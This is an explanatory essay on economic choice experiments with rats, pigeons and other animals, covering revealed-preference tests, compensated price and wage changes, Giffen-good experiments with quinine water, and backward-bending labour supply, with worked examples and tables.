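# Economic choice experiments on animals and what they show about non-human preferences

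## The theory under test and how an animal can be given a budget

In economic choice experiments on animals, researchers set the prices, incomes, risks or delays that an animal faces in the laboratory and record what it chooses. The early subjects were mostly rats and pigeons, and economists and psychologists ran the experiments together. The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues began such experiments in 1971 and published their first test in 1975, according to *Economics according to the rats (and pigeons too)* (1987), a chapter in a volume edited by Alvin Roth. In 1987 the group knew of no other economists with an animal laboratory, though psychologists had begun to analyse their experiments with economic models and biologists had adopted optimisation theory from economics.

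In the *Introduction* to their book on the research, Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995) write that the group began by asking whether the choices of individual animals agree with the more precise implications of economic theory and, if not, how the theory would have to change. If an animal's choices do agree with the theory, a harder question is what we can conclude about its preferences. Researchers now face the same difficulty with language models, whose choices they have begun to test in similar ways.

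### Inferring preference from choice

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy, without asking them. This method, called revealed preference, goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a consumer picks one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the choice reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out direct reversals, so a consumer who reveals a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion (Demuynck and Hjertstrand 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*).

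To illustrate the axiom, suppose an animal has 12 tokens to spend, and apples and grapes cost 1 token each. Its budget line, the set of combinations that cost exactly 12 tokens, runs from 12 apples and no grapes to 12 grapes and no apples. The animal takes 6 of each.

Now suppose the experimenter halves the price of apples. Apples become cheaper relative to grapes, and the animal's 12 tokens can also buy more of both fruits. To separate these two effects, economists use a compensated price change, in which they also adjust income so that the consumer can still just afford the old bundle. Six apples at half a token each and 6 grapes at one token each cost 9 tokens, so the experimenter cuts the income to 9.

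| Bundle | Cost at the old prices (income 12) | Cost at the new prices (income 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 apples, 6 grapes | 12 | 9 |
| 9 apples, 4.5 grapes | 13.5 | 9 |
| 4 apples, 7 grapes | 11 | 9 |

If the animal moves to 9 apples and 4.5 grapes, its choices are consistent. That bundle cost 13.5 tokens at the old prices, so the animal could not have bought it then and never turned it down. If the animal moves to 4 apples and 7 grapes, it violates WARP. It chose 6 and 6 when it could have bought that bundle for 11 tokens, and now it chooses that bundle when it can still afford 6 and 6. Any bundle on the new line with *a* apples would have cost 9 + *a*/2 tokens at the old prices, which is less than 12 whenever *a* is below 6. Every choice with fewer than 6 apples therefore breaks the axiom. This gives a testable prediction that after a compensated price cut, the animal will not take less of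 the good that became cheaper.

Three or more choices can also be inconsistent together even when no two of them contradict each other. An animal might get 2 tokens a day to buy an apple, a grape or a nut. On Monday an apple costs 2, a grape 1 and a nut 3, and the animal buys the apple over the grape. On Tuesday a grape costs 2, a nut 1 and an apple 3, and it buys the grape over the nut. On Wednesday a nut costs 2, an apple 1 and a grape 3, and it buys the nut over the apple. No two of these choices reverse each other, so the animal satisfies WARP, yet it has revealed a preference for apples over grapes, grapes over nuts and nuts over apples. These choices violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles of any length, provided that at least one preference in the cycle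 is strict, meaning that the bundle passed over was cheaper than the one taken.

The chain needed three goods, but most animal experiments offer only two. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, starts from Hugh Rose's 1958 proof that, with only two goods on linear budgets, any set of choices that satisfies WARP also satisfies the stronger axiom that forbids longer circles. A rat dividing its presses between two drinks can therefore violate WARP, but if it satisfies WARP, its choices cannot reveal intransitive preferences. To test transitivity separately, an experimenter needs at least three goods or a different design.

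An animal that passes chooses as if it were maximizing utility, like the consumer in textbooks. Samuelson's early successors assumed that an observer knew what a consumer would buy at every possible price and income, which no experiment can supply. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked instead from a finite list of purchases, and in 1982 Hal Varian helped to complete the proofs and gave GARP its name. They showed that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function, a rule assigning a number to every bundle, on which each chosen bundle scores at least as high as every other bundle the consumer could have bought within its budget. This function can be chosen so that larger bundles score higher, the score never jumps, and equal additions to a bundle never bring growing gains.

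For the consistent animal in the example, we can write the function down. The score of a bundle with *a* apples and *g* grapes is the smaller of *a* + *g* − 12 and *a*/2 + *g* − 8. The animal's choice at the old prices, 6 apples and 6 grapes, scores 0, and its choice at the new prices, 9 apples and 4.5 grapes, scores 1. In each case, no affordable bundle scores higher. No such function exists for the animal that moved to 4 apples and 7 grapes. Its choice at the old prices requires 6 and 6 to score higher than 4 and 7, but its choice at the new prices requires 4 and 7 to score at least as high as 6 and 6.

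The theorem has two qualifications. First, the function is rarely the only one that fits. In the example, any number from 7.5 to 9 can replace the 8. With 9 the animal's two bundles tie, so its choices do not settle whether it prefers the second bundle to the first or likes them equally. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* states more generally that a finite record of choices may not determine the underlying ordering. Second, the function must be "well-behaved". Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such restriction every possible record of purchases passes the test, because a consumer indifferent between all bundles may pick anything. The test can therefore rule out choices only if we assume that the consumer would always like a little more of something, which is not a safe assumption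 for a rat that has drunk its fill.

### Presses as money

An operant chamber is a box in which an animal earns food or drink by pressing a lever or pecking a key. *The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999) used a chamber measuring 30 by 35 by 28 centimetres inside a soundproof shell. Pressing either of two metal levers on one wall released a measured drop of flavoured sugar water, which contained alcohol in some sessions, onto a tray beside the lever. A white light above each lever stayed on while presses still released liquid and went out once the rat had used up its allowance.

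A rat's income is its allowance of lever presses. Most of the rats started with 80 presses a session, which they could divide between the levers as they liked. The price of a drink is the number of presses needed to get 0.1 millilitres of it, so when each press delivered 0.05 millilitres, both drinks had a price of 2. The budget line is then the standard textbook one, in which price times quantity for one drink plus price times quantity for the other equals 80.

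Sarbaum and colleagues changed the price of a drink by changing the size of the drop. One rat had been spending about 10 presses a session on a cherry drink and 70 on grape. When they halved the price of cherry by doubling its drop, the rat could get the same amounts of both drinks with about 75 presses, so they cut its budget to 76. This is the same kind of compensated price change as in the apples and grapes example.

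van Wingerden, Marx and Kalenscher (2015), in *Budget Constraints Affect Male Rats' Choices between Differently Priced Commodities*, let rats pay with nosepokes, pushes of the snout into a lit hole. A rat had 160 nosepokes a day, and two seconds at a bottle of chocolate or vanilla soymilk cost 4. In their illustration, a rat buys 30 helpings of chocolate and 10 of vanilla. If chocolate then rises to 5 and vanilla falls to 3, the old bundle costs 180, and the experimenters raise the budget to match; with the two prices swapped, they lower it to 140.

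A rat has to learn its budget by experiencing it over several days, so van Wingerden and colleagues held each combination of prices and income fixed for a block of ten daily sessions and excluded the first two. They also began every session with eight trials in which only one drink was available, four for each drink, so that the rat experienced both prices before choosing freely. The rats' choices varied nearly twice as much in the first two sessions of a block as in the next two, which suggests that the rats were still learning the budget and that excluding those sessions was justified.

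Van Wingerden and colleagues kept only sessions in which a rat used more than 85 per cent of its budget, and they dropped two of their eight rats for leaving too many sessions unfinished. The exclusion is reasonable, since an animal that stops short of the budget line is not making the choice that the theory describes. But it leaves only animals that still wanted more when their budget ran out, so the experimenters partly selected for the assumption that makes the axioms testable, which is that animals always want more.

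The other hidden assumption is that tastes do not change. A WARP test compares choices made weeks apart, and an animal whose tastes had shifted in between could fail it even if every choice matched its tastes at the time. The usual safeguard is to run the original conditions, change them, and then restore them, comparing each animal with itself. Kagel and Battalio (1980), in *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, report that consumption normally moves back toward its original level when the old prices return, but frequently does not reach it, as though the animal had formed a habit in the meantime.

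Both of these budget experiments used ratio schedules, in which the animal receives a reward after a set number of responses, or after a number that varies around a set average. The effort needed for each reward doesn't depend on how fast the animal works, so a ratio schedule acts like a price, or like a piece rate. An interval schedule instead rewards the first response after some time has passed, and earlier responses earn nothing. On a 30-second interval schedule, a rat that presses twice a minute at the right moments earns as much as one that presses a hundred times a minute. Rewards therefore have no fixed price, and an animal with two such levers does well to visit both, since a reward may have become available on one while it was pressing the other.

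Lever pressing can also represent work. The experimenter then limits the length of the session but lets the animal press as often as it likes. Kagel and Battalio write this as two constraints. Consumption equals the wage per press times the number of presses, and the length of the session equals the time spent pressing plus the time spent on anything else, which they count as leisure.

### Why economists used rats and pigeons

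One reason to experiment on animals is that it costs less. Kagel and Battalio had no exact figures, but they conservatively estimated that experiments on people cost four times as much as comparable experiments on animals. Researchers can also control animals more closely than law and ethics allow with people. Kagel and Battalio give the example of George Stigler and Gary Becker's hypothesis that people's tastes differ because of their histories, not their genes. A proper test would require taking offspring away from their parents.

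Kagel and Battalio also point out that economists' data on spending and work mostly describe groups, whose totals can violate the theory even when every member obeys it. A failed test on national figures therefore doesn't refute the theory for individuals. A single pigeon's record avoids this problem. Animal experiments also use real rewards. Earlier experimenters had asked people to state preferences when little depended on the answer, whereas the food and drink in an operant chamber are part of the animal's daily life for weeks or months.

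Continuity across species is another reason to test the theory on animals. Kagel and Battalio assume that behaviour, like physiology, carries over from one species to another with some variation, and they argue that economic laws would be almost unique in biology if they held only for humans. They add that a genuine break between species would also be informative. Van Wingerden and colleagues repeat a bolder version of the argument, in which animals are a test of first principles. They ask why anyone should trust the theory with the world economy if it cannot account for a rat in a box.

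The philosopher Armin Schulz argues in *Phylogenetic Economics* (2024) that when a rat's choices fit a theory, this neither confirms nor refutes the theory as an account of people. Several rival theories of human choice, including expected utility theory, have each had decades of success in some settings, and he suggests treating them as models that each capture part of a varied reality. Animal data can help to show which environments favour which kind of decision-making, but only after researchers correct for the resemblances that related species inherit from common ancestors. His warning about inferences from rats to people seems right, but it does not address whether the rat's own choices fit the theory, which is what matters for the study of non-human preferences.

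A more familiar complaint is that economic theory describes agents who calculate, and rats do not. Kagel and Battalio reply that the theory does not require calculation. They quote Samuelson's comparison with physics, where a particle's path can minimise or maximise some quantity although the particle has no purposes. This reply defends the experiments but leaves open what "the animal prefers A" means. It can mean that the animal chose A, that it is disposed to choose A under other conditions, or that it is in a mental state of wanting A more than B. Consistent choices establish the first, but whether they establish either of the others is disputed.

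In *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, Rachlin, Green and colleagues stay close to the modest reading by treating demand theory less as a psychological theory than as a definition of psychological utility. Kagel and Battalio thought observation might in principle distinguish an animal that really optimises from one that only behaves as if it does. This would require predictions that hold in one case and fail in the other, and in 1980 they knew of nobody who had tried to find them.

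## Changing prices: rats and pigeons as consumers

Kagel and Battalio, then at Texas A&M University, ran their consumer experiments with two psychologists from Stony Brook, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green. In *La théorie des choix rationnels et le comportement animal (1970-1995)*, Charest (2007) counted more than 50 articles and chapters on animal choice that the four published between 1975 and 1995, together or with others, and found that economists showed very little enthusiasm for this work.

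*Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1975) reported the first test, two series of experiments on rats. In one series the rats chose between root beer and Tom Collins mix, a nonalcoholic sweet-and-sour cocktail base, and in the other between food and water. The rats paid in lever presses. In both series, when prices changed, they took more of the good that had become cheaper and less of the one that had become more expensive.

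The experimenters changed prices once consumption had settled and later returned them to their original level, or baseline. Psychologists call this an ABA design. The experimenters then usually repeated the change or tried the opposite one, such as cutting a price they had earlier raised.

### Substitution and income effects

Economists call a buyer's response to the change in relative prices the substitution effect, and the response to the change in purchasing power the income effect. *Experimenting to Demonstrate the Law of Demand* (Maloney, 2004) separates the two with simplified figures for a rat buying cups of root beer and Collins mix.

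| Condition | Presses allowed | Price of root beer | Price of Collins mix | Root beer bought | Collins mix bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 60 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Root beer cheaper, income cut | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Root beer cheaper, income restored | 60 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

At the new prices the old bundle costs 40 presses, so the second row is a compensated price change. The rat goes from 4 cups of root beer to 5, and since it could have carried on exactly as before, that extra cup is the substitution effect. Giving back the other 20 presses adds a sixth cup, which is the income effect. For small changes, economists write the relation as the Slutsky equation:

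∂x/∂p = s − x · ∂x/∂M

Here x is the quantity of the good, p its price, M the buyer's income and s the substitution effect. The theory requires that s is never positive, but ∂x/∂M, the response to income, can have either sign because a richer buyer may want more of a good or less of it.

This is why the compensated change is the stricter test. When a price falls and income stays put, the new budget line lies outside the old one everywhere except at the end where the animal buys none of the cheaper good. If the animal buys some of that good and spends all its presses, it could not have afforded its new bundle before, so the new choice cannot contradict the old one. An animal could therefore respond to an ordinary price cut in almost any way and still satisfy WARP. After a compensated change, as with the apples and grapes, WARP rules out every choice on one side of the old bundle.

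*Demand curves for animal consumers* (Kagel, Battalio and colleagues, 1981) found that the ordinary and compensated demand curves both slope down. The theory predicts a downward slope only for the compensated curve, and is consistent with an ordinary curve that slopes either way. *Commodity-Choice Behavior with Pigeons as Subjects* (Battalio, Kagel and colleagues, 1981) extended the work to pigeons. Reviewing their commodity experiments in *Commodity-choice behavior I*, Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995) write that compensated price rises consistently reduced consumption of both essential and nonessential goods.

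Later experiments gave similar results. Sarbaum and colleagues made compensated price changes for five rats, each with two pairs of drinks, and in all ten cases the rat drank less of the drink that had become relatively more expensive. The size of the response varied widely. When cherry drink became cheaper for one rat, it went from drinking about half a millilitre of cherry per session to 4.4, and cut its grape drink from 3.5 to 1.6. After the same change in relative prices with a pair that included an alcoholic drink, this rat cut its alcoholic drink only from 3.5 millilitres to 3.1. These results support the theory, although an animal that distributed its presses at random along the budget line could shift its average in the same direction.

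van Wingerden and colleagues put a number on the income effect by changing the prices of chocolate and vanilla soymilk both with and without compensation. They measured elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by one per cent, here relative to the price of the other drink. For chocolate, the rats' favourite, it was −0.69 without compensation and −0.28 with it. When chocolate was dear, it made up about 61 per cent of the rats' choices on the old budget and about 70 per cent on the compensated one.

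That gap might have been an artefact. Rats compensated for a higher chocolate price had more nosepokes and so could make more choices. If a rat used the extra choices on chocolate at the end of the session, its income would seem to have changed its tastes. Van Wingerden and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of choices and still found a difference. They conclude that the budget affects choices from the start of a session, but this seems too strong, because the difference in chocolate's share became statistically reliable only from about the 28th choice.

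### Food and water, root beer and quinine

In the 1981 demand-curve study, Kagel and colleagues also found that essential goods behaved as gross complements, while nonessential goods were independent of each other or gross substitutes. Two goods are gross complements if a rise in the price of one, with income unchanged, reduces purchases of the other, and gross substitutes if it increases them. "Gross" means that the income effect is included. In Maloney's table, the rat's purchases of Collins mix rise from 4 cups to 6 when root beer gets cheaper and income stays at 60, so the two drinks are gross complements. Under the compensated change, purchases of Collins mix fall from 4 cups to 3. That fall is unavoidable with only two goods and a fully spent budget, because buying more of one means buying less of the other.

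Food and water count as complements in this finding merely because the rat's demand for food is inelastic, meaning that consumption falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. When food becomes more expensive, the rat spends more presses on it to keep up its intake. Those presses have to come from water, whose price has not changed, so the rat drinks less. If the rat spends the same number of presses on a good whatever its price, the goods are independent, and if it spends fewer when the price rises, they are substitutes. In a box with two levers, these labels describe how the animal divides its presses, but they don't show whether it needs the goods together, as we need left and right shoes.

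*Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, a 1976 chapter by Rachlin and colleagues, treats substitutability as the economic concept that applies most directly to choice experiments. *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water* (1991) measured it by how much rats shifted their lever presses when the relative price of two rewards changed. The shift was smallest between food and water. It was largest when both levers delivered electrical brain stimulation, and nearly as large between stimulation and either food or water. Brain stimulation can therefore substitute for food or water, although food and water are poor substitutes for each other. This pattern isn't irrational, because a good substitute for something need not be preferred to it.

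"Essential" also describes the animal's circumstances as much as the good. Hursh and Roma (2015), in *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice*, distinguish a closed economy, in which the animal can get the good only by working for it, from an open one, in which the experimenter also provides it free. Demand for food is inelastic over a wide range of prices in a closed economy and can be quite elastic in an open one. They describe monkeys that worked for food pellets with no other food available, and for saccharin-sweetened water with other water at hand. As the price went from 10 responses to more than 370, the monkeys worked harder for food over much of the range and generally worked less for saccharin. Hursh and Roma fit such curves with the equation

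log Q = log Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

in which Q is consumption, C is the cost in responses, Q₀ is what the animal would take if the good were free, and k reflects the range of the data. The remaining number, α, measures how quickly consumption gives way as cost rises. It allows comparisons between goods as different as pellets and drugs. But a low α for food may only mean that nobody is feeding the animal after the session.

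### Where the theory failed

The worst failure came in the food and water series. The experimenters made one good much cheaper and the other much more expensive, rotating the budget line through the bundle the rats had been choosing so that they could still afford it. Kagel and Battalio write that hungry and thirsty rats consistently left part of their allowance unspent and lost enough weight to threaten their survival. They add that nothing in existing economic theory would have led them to expect this.

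How bad this is for the theory depends on what the rats gave up. If a rat ended with less food and less water than before, it violated WARP, because it could have bought either bundle under either set of prices. If it gave up only one of them, the result still conflicts with the assumption that an animal always wants more. One possible explanation is that rats short of water eat less dry food, so a rat that failed to shift enough presses to the more expensive water lever might lose its appetite and stop. The problem would then be a failure to learn the new prices, which would also explain why only large rotations caused it. The experiments do not settle whether this happened, and van Wingerden and colleagues' later rule of dropping unfinished sessions could have removed such failures from the data.

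Pigeons can also lose weight even when they are able to earn more food. Madden, Dake and colleagues (2005), in *Labor Supply and Consumption of Food in a Closed Economy*, had four pigeons earn all their food by pecking a key. At the highest price, a fixed 768 pecks for three pellets, two of the birds fell to 70 per cent of their normal weight. The experimenters ended the condition and switched both birds to a schedule with the same average price but an unpredictable number of pecks. In the first session one bird pecked more than 128,000 times and the other more than 97,000, and both earned more food than before, one of them more than three times as much. A price in pecks per pellet therefore leaves out something that matters to the animal, perhaps the chance that the next peck will bring food.

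The other failure, reported by Kagel and Battalio, is that consumption did not always return fully to baseline when the old prices were restored. For one rat choosing between root beer and Tom Collins mix, they compared average root beer consumption over the last ten days of each condition. The average after the old prices returned still differed from the first baseline (t = 3.13 with 18 degrees of freedom, significant at the 1 per cent level). That test treats ten consecutive days from one rat as ten independent observations, which probably makes the difference look more certain than it was. The pattern did not appear in every animal, and Kagel and Battalio could not identify its cause. Van Wingerden and colleagues' data show a similar shift. At identical prices, rats chose chocolate 76 per cent of the time in the first baseline block, 86 per cent in the second and 87 per cent in the third.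 The share in the first block varied widely between rats, so part of the shift may be learning.

Habit does not fully explain these results. If habit slowed the animals' response, consumption should move gradually towards its new level after a price change. But Kagel and Battalio sometimes saw an animal buy more of the cheaper good in the first days than it later settled on.

### The search for Giffen goods

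In theory, an ordinary demand curve can slope either way, so there might be a good that people buy more of when its price rises. Economists call this a Giffen good, and the textbook example is the potato in the Irish famine. A poor family lives mostly on potatoes with a little meat. When potatoes become more expensive, the family can no longer afford the meat and replaces it with more potatoes. A Giffen good must be an inferior good, one that people buy more of as they get poorer, and it must take up a large part of the budget.

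Battalio, Kagel and Carl Kogut set out to create these conditions for rats in 1991. McDonough's *Of Rats and Economists* (2003) presents their paper as bringing together two traditions, the long search for Giffen behaviour in the real world and the newer practice of experimenting on animals. Six rats spent about three hours a day in the chamber, where they got all their daily liquid from two levers. One press bought 0.05 cubic centimetres of root beer or 0.1 of water made bitter with quinine. Quinine water stood in for the potato because it gave more liquid per press but was less pleasant.

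The rats began with 110 presses. The experimenters then cut each rat's income so far that it could match its previous total intake only by drinking nothing but quinine water. Last, they kept income at the lower level and raised the quinine drop to 0.15, which cut its price by a third. A rat for which quinine water is a Giffen good should drink less of it after the price cut. Maloney (2002), in *Experimental Test of the Giffen Good*, reproduces the results, in cubic centimetres of quinine water a day:

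| Rat | High income | Low income | Low income, cheaper quinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 531 | 4.80 | 4.92 | 4.95 |
| 532 | 5.02 | 7.74 | 6.87 |
| 533 | 5.36 | 5.12 | 6.54 |
| 541 | 7.52 | 5.80 | 7.89 |
| 542 | 3.04 | 7.08 | 4.38 |
| 543 | 3.90 | 5.86 | 4.74 |

Rats 532, 542 and 543 drank more quinine water when they became poorer and less when it became cheaper. The decrease when it became cheaper was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for rats 542 and 543, but not for rat 532 (p = 0.12). The mechanism is clear in rat 543, whose total intake stayed near 7 cubic centimetres throughout. Cheaper quinine water let it get that volume with fewer presses, and it used the presses it saved to increase its root beer intake from about 0.8 cubic centimetres to 2.2.

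Maloney doubts that these rats were choosing rationally, because two of the three fail a numerical check based on the Slutsky equation. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the equation is exact only for small changes and the experimenters had cut both income and price by about a third. A direct comparison of the bundles needs no approximation. Under the first budget, rat 543 could have bought either of its later bundles, and under the last budget it could have bought the second. Its choices therefore rank the first bundle highest, then the third, then the second, and none contradicts that order. Rats 532 and 542 were also consistent in their choices. However, the three budget lines hardly cross, so the rats had little opportunity to choose inconsistently.

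Maloney's other objections are stronger. The experimenters also ran compensated price changes on the same animals. Of the three Giffen rats, 532 responded in the opposite direction from the prediction, and the other two showed no significant effect. When the experimenters repeated the tests, only some rats behaved as before. The most consistent Giffen rat was 532, even though its choices in the compensated test did not fit the theory that explains Giffen goods.

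The evidence also includes solid food. Hastjarjo, Silberberg and Hursh (1990), in *Quinine Pellets as an Inferior Good and a Giffen Good in Rats*, had already studied four rats that earned their whole daily food ration on two levers, one of which delivered two ordinary pellets and one laced with quinine. In their 1995 summary, Kagel, Battalio and Green considered the existence of a Giffen good confirmed, "at least for some individuals".

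### The human counterpart

Kagel and Battalio ran comparable experiments on people in token economies, institutions whose residents earn tokens by working and spend them on goods. They could change prices for long-term psychiatric patients, some of them at Central Islip in New York, and follow each person's purchases much as they did with rats. They chose patients in large part because they could not afford to set up a token system for volunteer households. The patients' consumption, too, often did not return fully to its old level when the old prices came back.

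A more elaborate token economy in Toronto housed volunteers for 98 days to study the effects of heavy cannabis use. The volunteers wove woollen belts on hand looms for 2.50 Canadian dollars each and paid for meals, drink and recreation from their earnings. In a pilot study, volunteers went on strike halfway through and won higher wages. Kagel and Battalio mention the strike to answer critics who thought token economies make people passive responders. The strike also shows a limit of the comparison with animals, because a rat can adjust to its budget line but cannot bargain over it. Its choices therefore show only how it responds to the terms on offer.

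Animals can use tokens, as capuchin monkeys did in trades with experimenters. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) gave pigeons green tokens exchangeable for food, red ones for water and white ones for either, and the birds divided their earnings so they could both eat and drink.

### How much a few animals can show

These samples are tiny compared with economists' surveys of thousands of households. Kagel and Battalio argue that two to four animals of the same strain have been enough in practice to produce repeatable results. The animals share much of their ancestry and upbringing, the experimenters control almost everything else, and each animal supplies weeks of data. Kagel and Battalio think limited money is better spent on another strain or species than on more rats of the same kind. Their argument gives good support to the claim that the price change caused the shift in consumption, but less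 to claims about how common a response is. In the Giffen experiment, for example, three of six rats responded one way and three did not.

The figures are also averages over settled behaviour, usually the last five or ten days of a condition. The theory predicts this settled behaviour but little about how animals reach it. The psychologists' matching law offered a rival explanation of the same averages, but in computer simulations Rachlin and colleagues found that an animal maximizing its overall rate of reward would also obey the matching law. The price experiments therefore support the conclusion that the small number of rats and pigeons tested usually bought less of a good whose compensated price had risen, once they had had time to adjust.

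## Changing wages: animals that work for food

In wage experiments, unlike in most price experiments, the animal sets its own income by choosing how much to work. B. F. Skinner noted in 1953 that ratio schedules correspond to piecework. Kagel, Battalio and Green (1995), in *Labor-supply behavior I*, use this correspondence to treat the animal as choosing between two goods, income and leisure. The amounts it chooses determine how much it works.

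### Why higher pay can mean less work

The two constraints that Kagel and Battalio place on earnings and time combine into a single budget line if every response takes about the same time *t*, as they assume. At a wage of *r* per peck, a bird that pecks *W* times in a session of length *T* earns *C* = *rW* and has *L* = *T* − *tW* left for leisure, so:

C = (r/t)(T − L)

The bird gives up *r*/*t* of food for each extra second of leisure, so it gives up more when the wage is higher. By itself, this substitution effect should make the bird work more. But a higher wage also lets the bird earn its old amount of food with fewer pecks, and a bird that wants more leisure as it gets richer will use some of that gain to work less. If this second effect is larger, work falls as wages rise, which economists call a backward-bending labour supply curve. This can happen even when leisure is a normal good,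 whereas a Giffen good has to be an inferior good.

Kagel and Battalio drew a backward-bending curve for a rat pressing a lever for alcohol, using data that the psychologists Richard Meisch and Travis Thompson had published in 1973. Beside it they drew a similar curve for a person working for alcohol in a simplified token economy. They believed these were the first published backward-bending curves based on individual workers, although textbooks contained many hypothetical ones. They sketched both curves freehand through the points, and the human curve had less than half as many points as the rat's, so the drawings show little more than the shape of the relation.

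The pigeons that earned all their food by pecking showed the same pattern. As the number of pecks required per pellet rose, which amounts to a falling wage, they pecked more at first and then less. Madden and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that pecking peaked at between about 140 and 410 pecks per pellet, depending on the bird, on schedules with a fixed number of pecks. The top figure is an extrapolation, since the highest requirement they tested was 256 pecks.

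Reinagel (2021), in *Rational regulation of water-seeking effort in rodents*, measured the backward-bending part in more detail. Rats lived in cages where their only water came from a visual task. To get a drop of water, a rat licked a sensor to start a trial, watched a field of moving dots, and then licked on the side the dots were moving towards. The rats were right about three quarters of the time. Reinagel kept the drop size constant for a week or two before changing it. All four rats with round-the-clock access to the task did fewer trials a day when the drops were larger, but drank more water.

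Reinagel explains both results by assuming that a rat chooses the number of trials, *n*, that maximises

U = (α + 1) ln(wn + 1) − wn − βn

Here *w* is the expected amount of water per trial in millilitres, α is the amount the rat would drink if water were free, and β is the cost of one trial. The first two terms give the value of the water, which rises by less and less with each millilitre and falls once the rat has drunk more than α. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of trials:

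n* = (α + 1)/(w + β) − 1/w

With Reinagel's example values, α = 25 and β = 0.01, the formula gives these figures:

| Water per trial (ml) | Trials a day | Water a day (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,364 | 1.4 |
| 0.0025 | 1,680 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 12.0 |
| 0.04 | 495 | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 226 | 22.6 |

At very low wages, work rises with the wage because a trial brings hardly enough water to be worth the effort. At higher wages, work falls as the rat gets closer to the amount it would drink for free. Reinagel did not test the lowest wages because it would have been unethical to leave the rats without enough water. Reinagel built the equation from these same data, so its good fit shows that utility maximisation can produce such behaviour but does not independently test whether it does.

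### Halving the wage and making up the difference

Theory allows an animal to work either more or less when only its wage changes, so a stricter test needs a compensated change, as it did with prices. Battalio, Kagel and Green ran such a test on four pigeons in *Labor supply behavior of animal workers* (1979). They returned to the subject in *Income-leisure tradeoffs of animal workers* (1981). Kagel and Battalio report that once a bird's pecking had settled, the experimenters halved its wage and gave it half its usual food income free, spread over the session. A bird that pecked as much as before would get the same amount of food.

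Suppose a bird pecks 6,000 times a session and earns 120 helpings of food, one for every 50 pecks. The experimenter then gives it 60 helpings free each session and one more for every 100 pecks.

| Pecks | Helpings at the old wage | Helpings at half the wage, with 60 free |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 6,000 | 120 | 120 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 140 |

If the bird now pecks 8,000 times for 140 helpings, it contradicts its earlier choice, because under the old terms it could have had 160 helpings for the same work and chose to peck 6,000 times for 120 instead. Dropping to 4,000 pecks and 100 helpings is consistent with that choice, since the bird could not have got that much food for so little work before. The theory therefore rules out an increase in work. All four birds pecked less and got less food.

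If each bird had been equally likely to move either way, all four would have moved in this direction one time in sixteen, so the repetitions matter. Kagel and Battalio report further tests at four different starting wages and with different amounts of free food. The result held at every wage except the very highest. Kagel and Battalio could not tell whether the birds' labour supply was very unstable at that wage or the experience of such a high wage had changed their preferences. Each data point in this region took three months or more to collect, while the birds were held at 80 per cent of their normal weight. Comparing two conditions therefore takes at least half a year of a bird's life, which makes the assumption of unchanging tastes harder to defend.

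Green, Kagel and Battalio (1987), in *Consumption-Leisure Tradeoffs in Pigeons*, cut the wage by halving the duration of each food delivery while keeping the average number of pecks per delivery the same. They added free deliveries to make up the difference. The pigeons again pecked less and ate less, and the reductions were larger when the initial wage was lower.

Green and colleagues compare this procedure to a negative income tax, under which a government pays poor households a guaranteed sum and withdraws part of it as they earn more. The free deliveries correspond to the guaranteed sum, and the smaller portions correspond to the withdrawal, which also reduces the reward for extra work. The comparison is imperfect because the free food was only just enough to let the pigeons keep their old combination of food and work. A household that works its usual hours under a negative income tax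 normally ends up with more money than before, so an income effect would also reduce its work. The experiment isolates the substitution effect and gives no reason to expect people to respond by a similar amount.

### Other reasons to press less

An animal might work less for reasons that involve no trade between food and leisure. Perhaps smaller rewards simply produce weaker responding, as in traditional theories of reinforcement. Or an animal may have a target, such as the food it needs to stay healthy, and stop when it gets there. These accounts make different predictions:

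| Account | Wage rises, nothing else changes | Wage halved, half of income free |
|---|---|---|
| Larger rewards produce more work | More work | Less work |
| The animal works to a fixed target | Less work | No change |
| The animal trades food against leisure | More or less work | Less work |

In the compensated test, pigeons could have kept their old food intake by doing their old amount of work, but they pecked less and ate less. This is evidence against a fixed intake target. The weaker reinforcement account fits the result, since it also predicts less pecking when each peck brings less food, but it conflicts with experiments that change the wage alone, in which animals often work more when the wage falls. Only the trade-off account fits both sets of results, though it was easier to fit because it allows work to rise or fall when the wage alone changes.

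Reward size can affect effort differently over short periods. Reinagel discusses a study in which mice worked harder for larger rewards when the experimenters changed the size many times within a two-hour session. A mouse loses little by resting for a few minutes until the rewards get larger, but a rat whose rewards stay small for a week has to work or go thirsty. How hard an animal works is therefore a poor guide to how much it wants a reward unless we also know how much it gets per response and how long that amount will stay the same.

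Experiments can also change the size of each reward without changing the wage. Kagel and Battalio cite an experiment by James Allison and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever 5 times for 5 licks at a water tube, 10 times for 10 licks, or 20 times for 20, so the wage was always one lick per press. When the tube was close to the lever, the rats' response rates did not differ significantly.

Satiation is a more serious rival explanation in experiments where only the wage rises, because an animal that gets more food for each response fills up faster. Satiation alone cannot explain the compensated results. The pigeons had eaten less than in the baseline condition, so they should have kept pecking if fullness alone had stopped them there. Satiation is also part of the economic account, since Reinagel's formula includes a satiety point.

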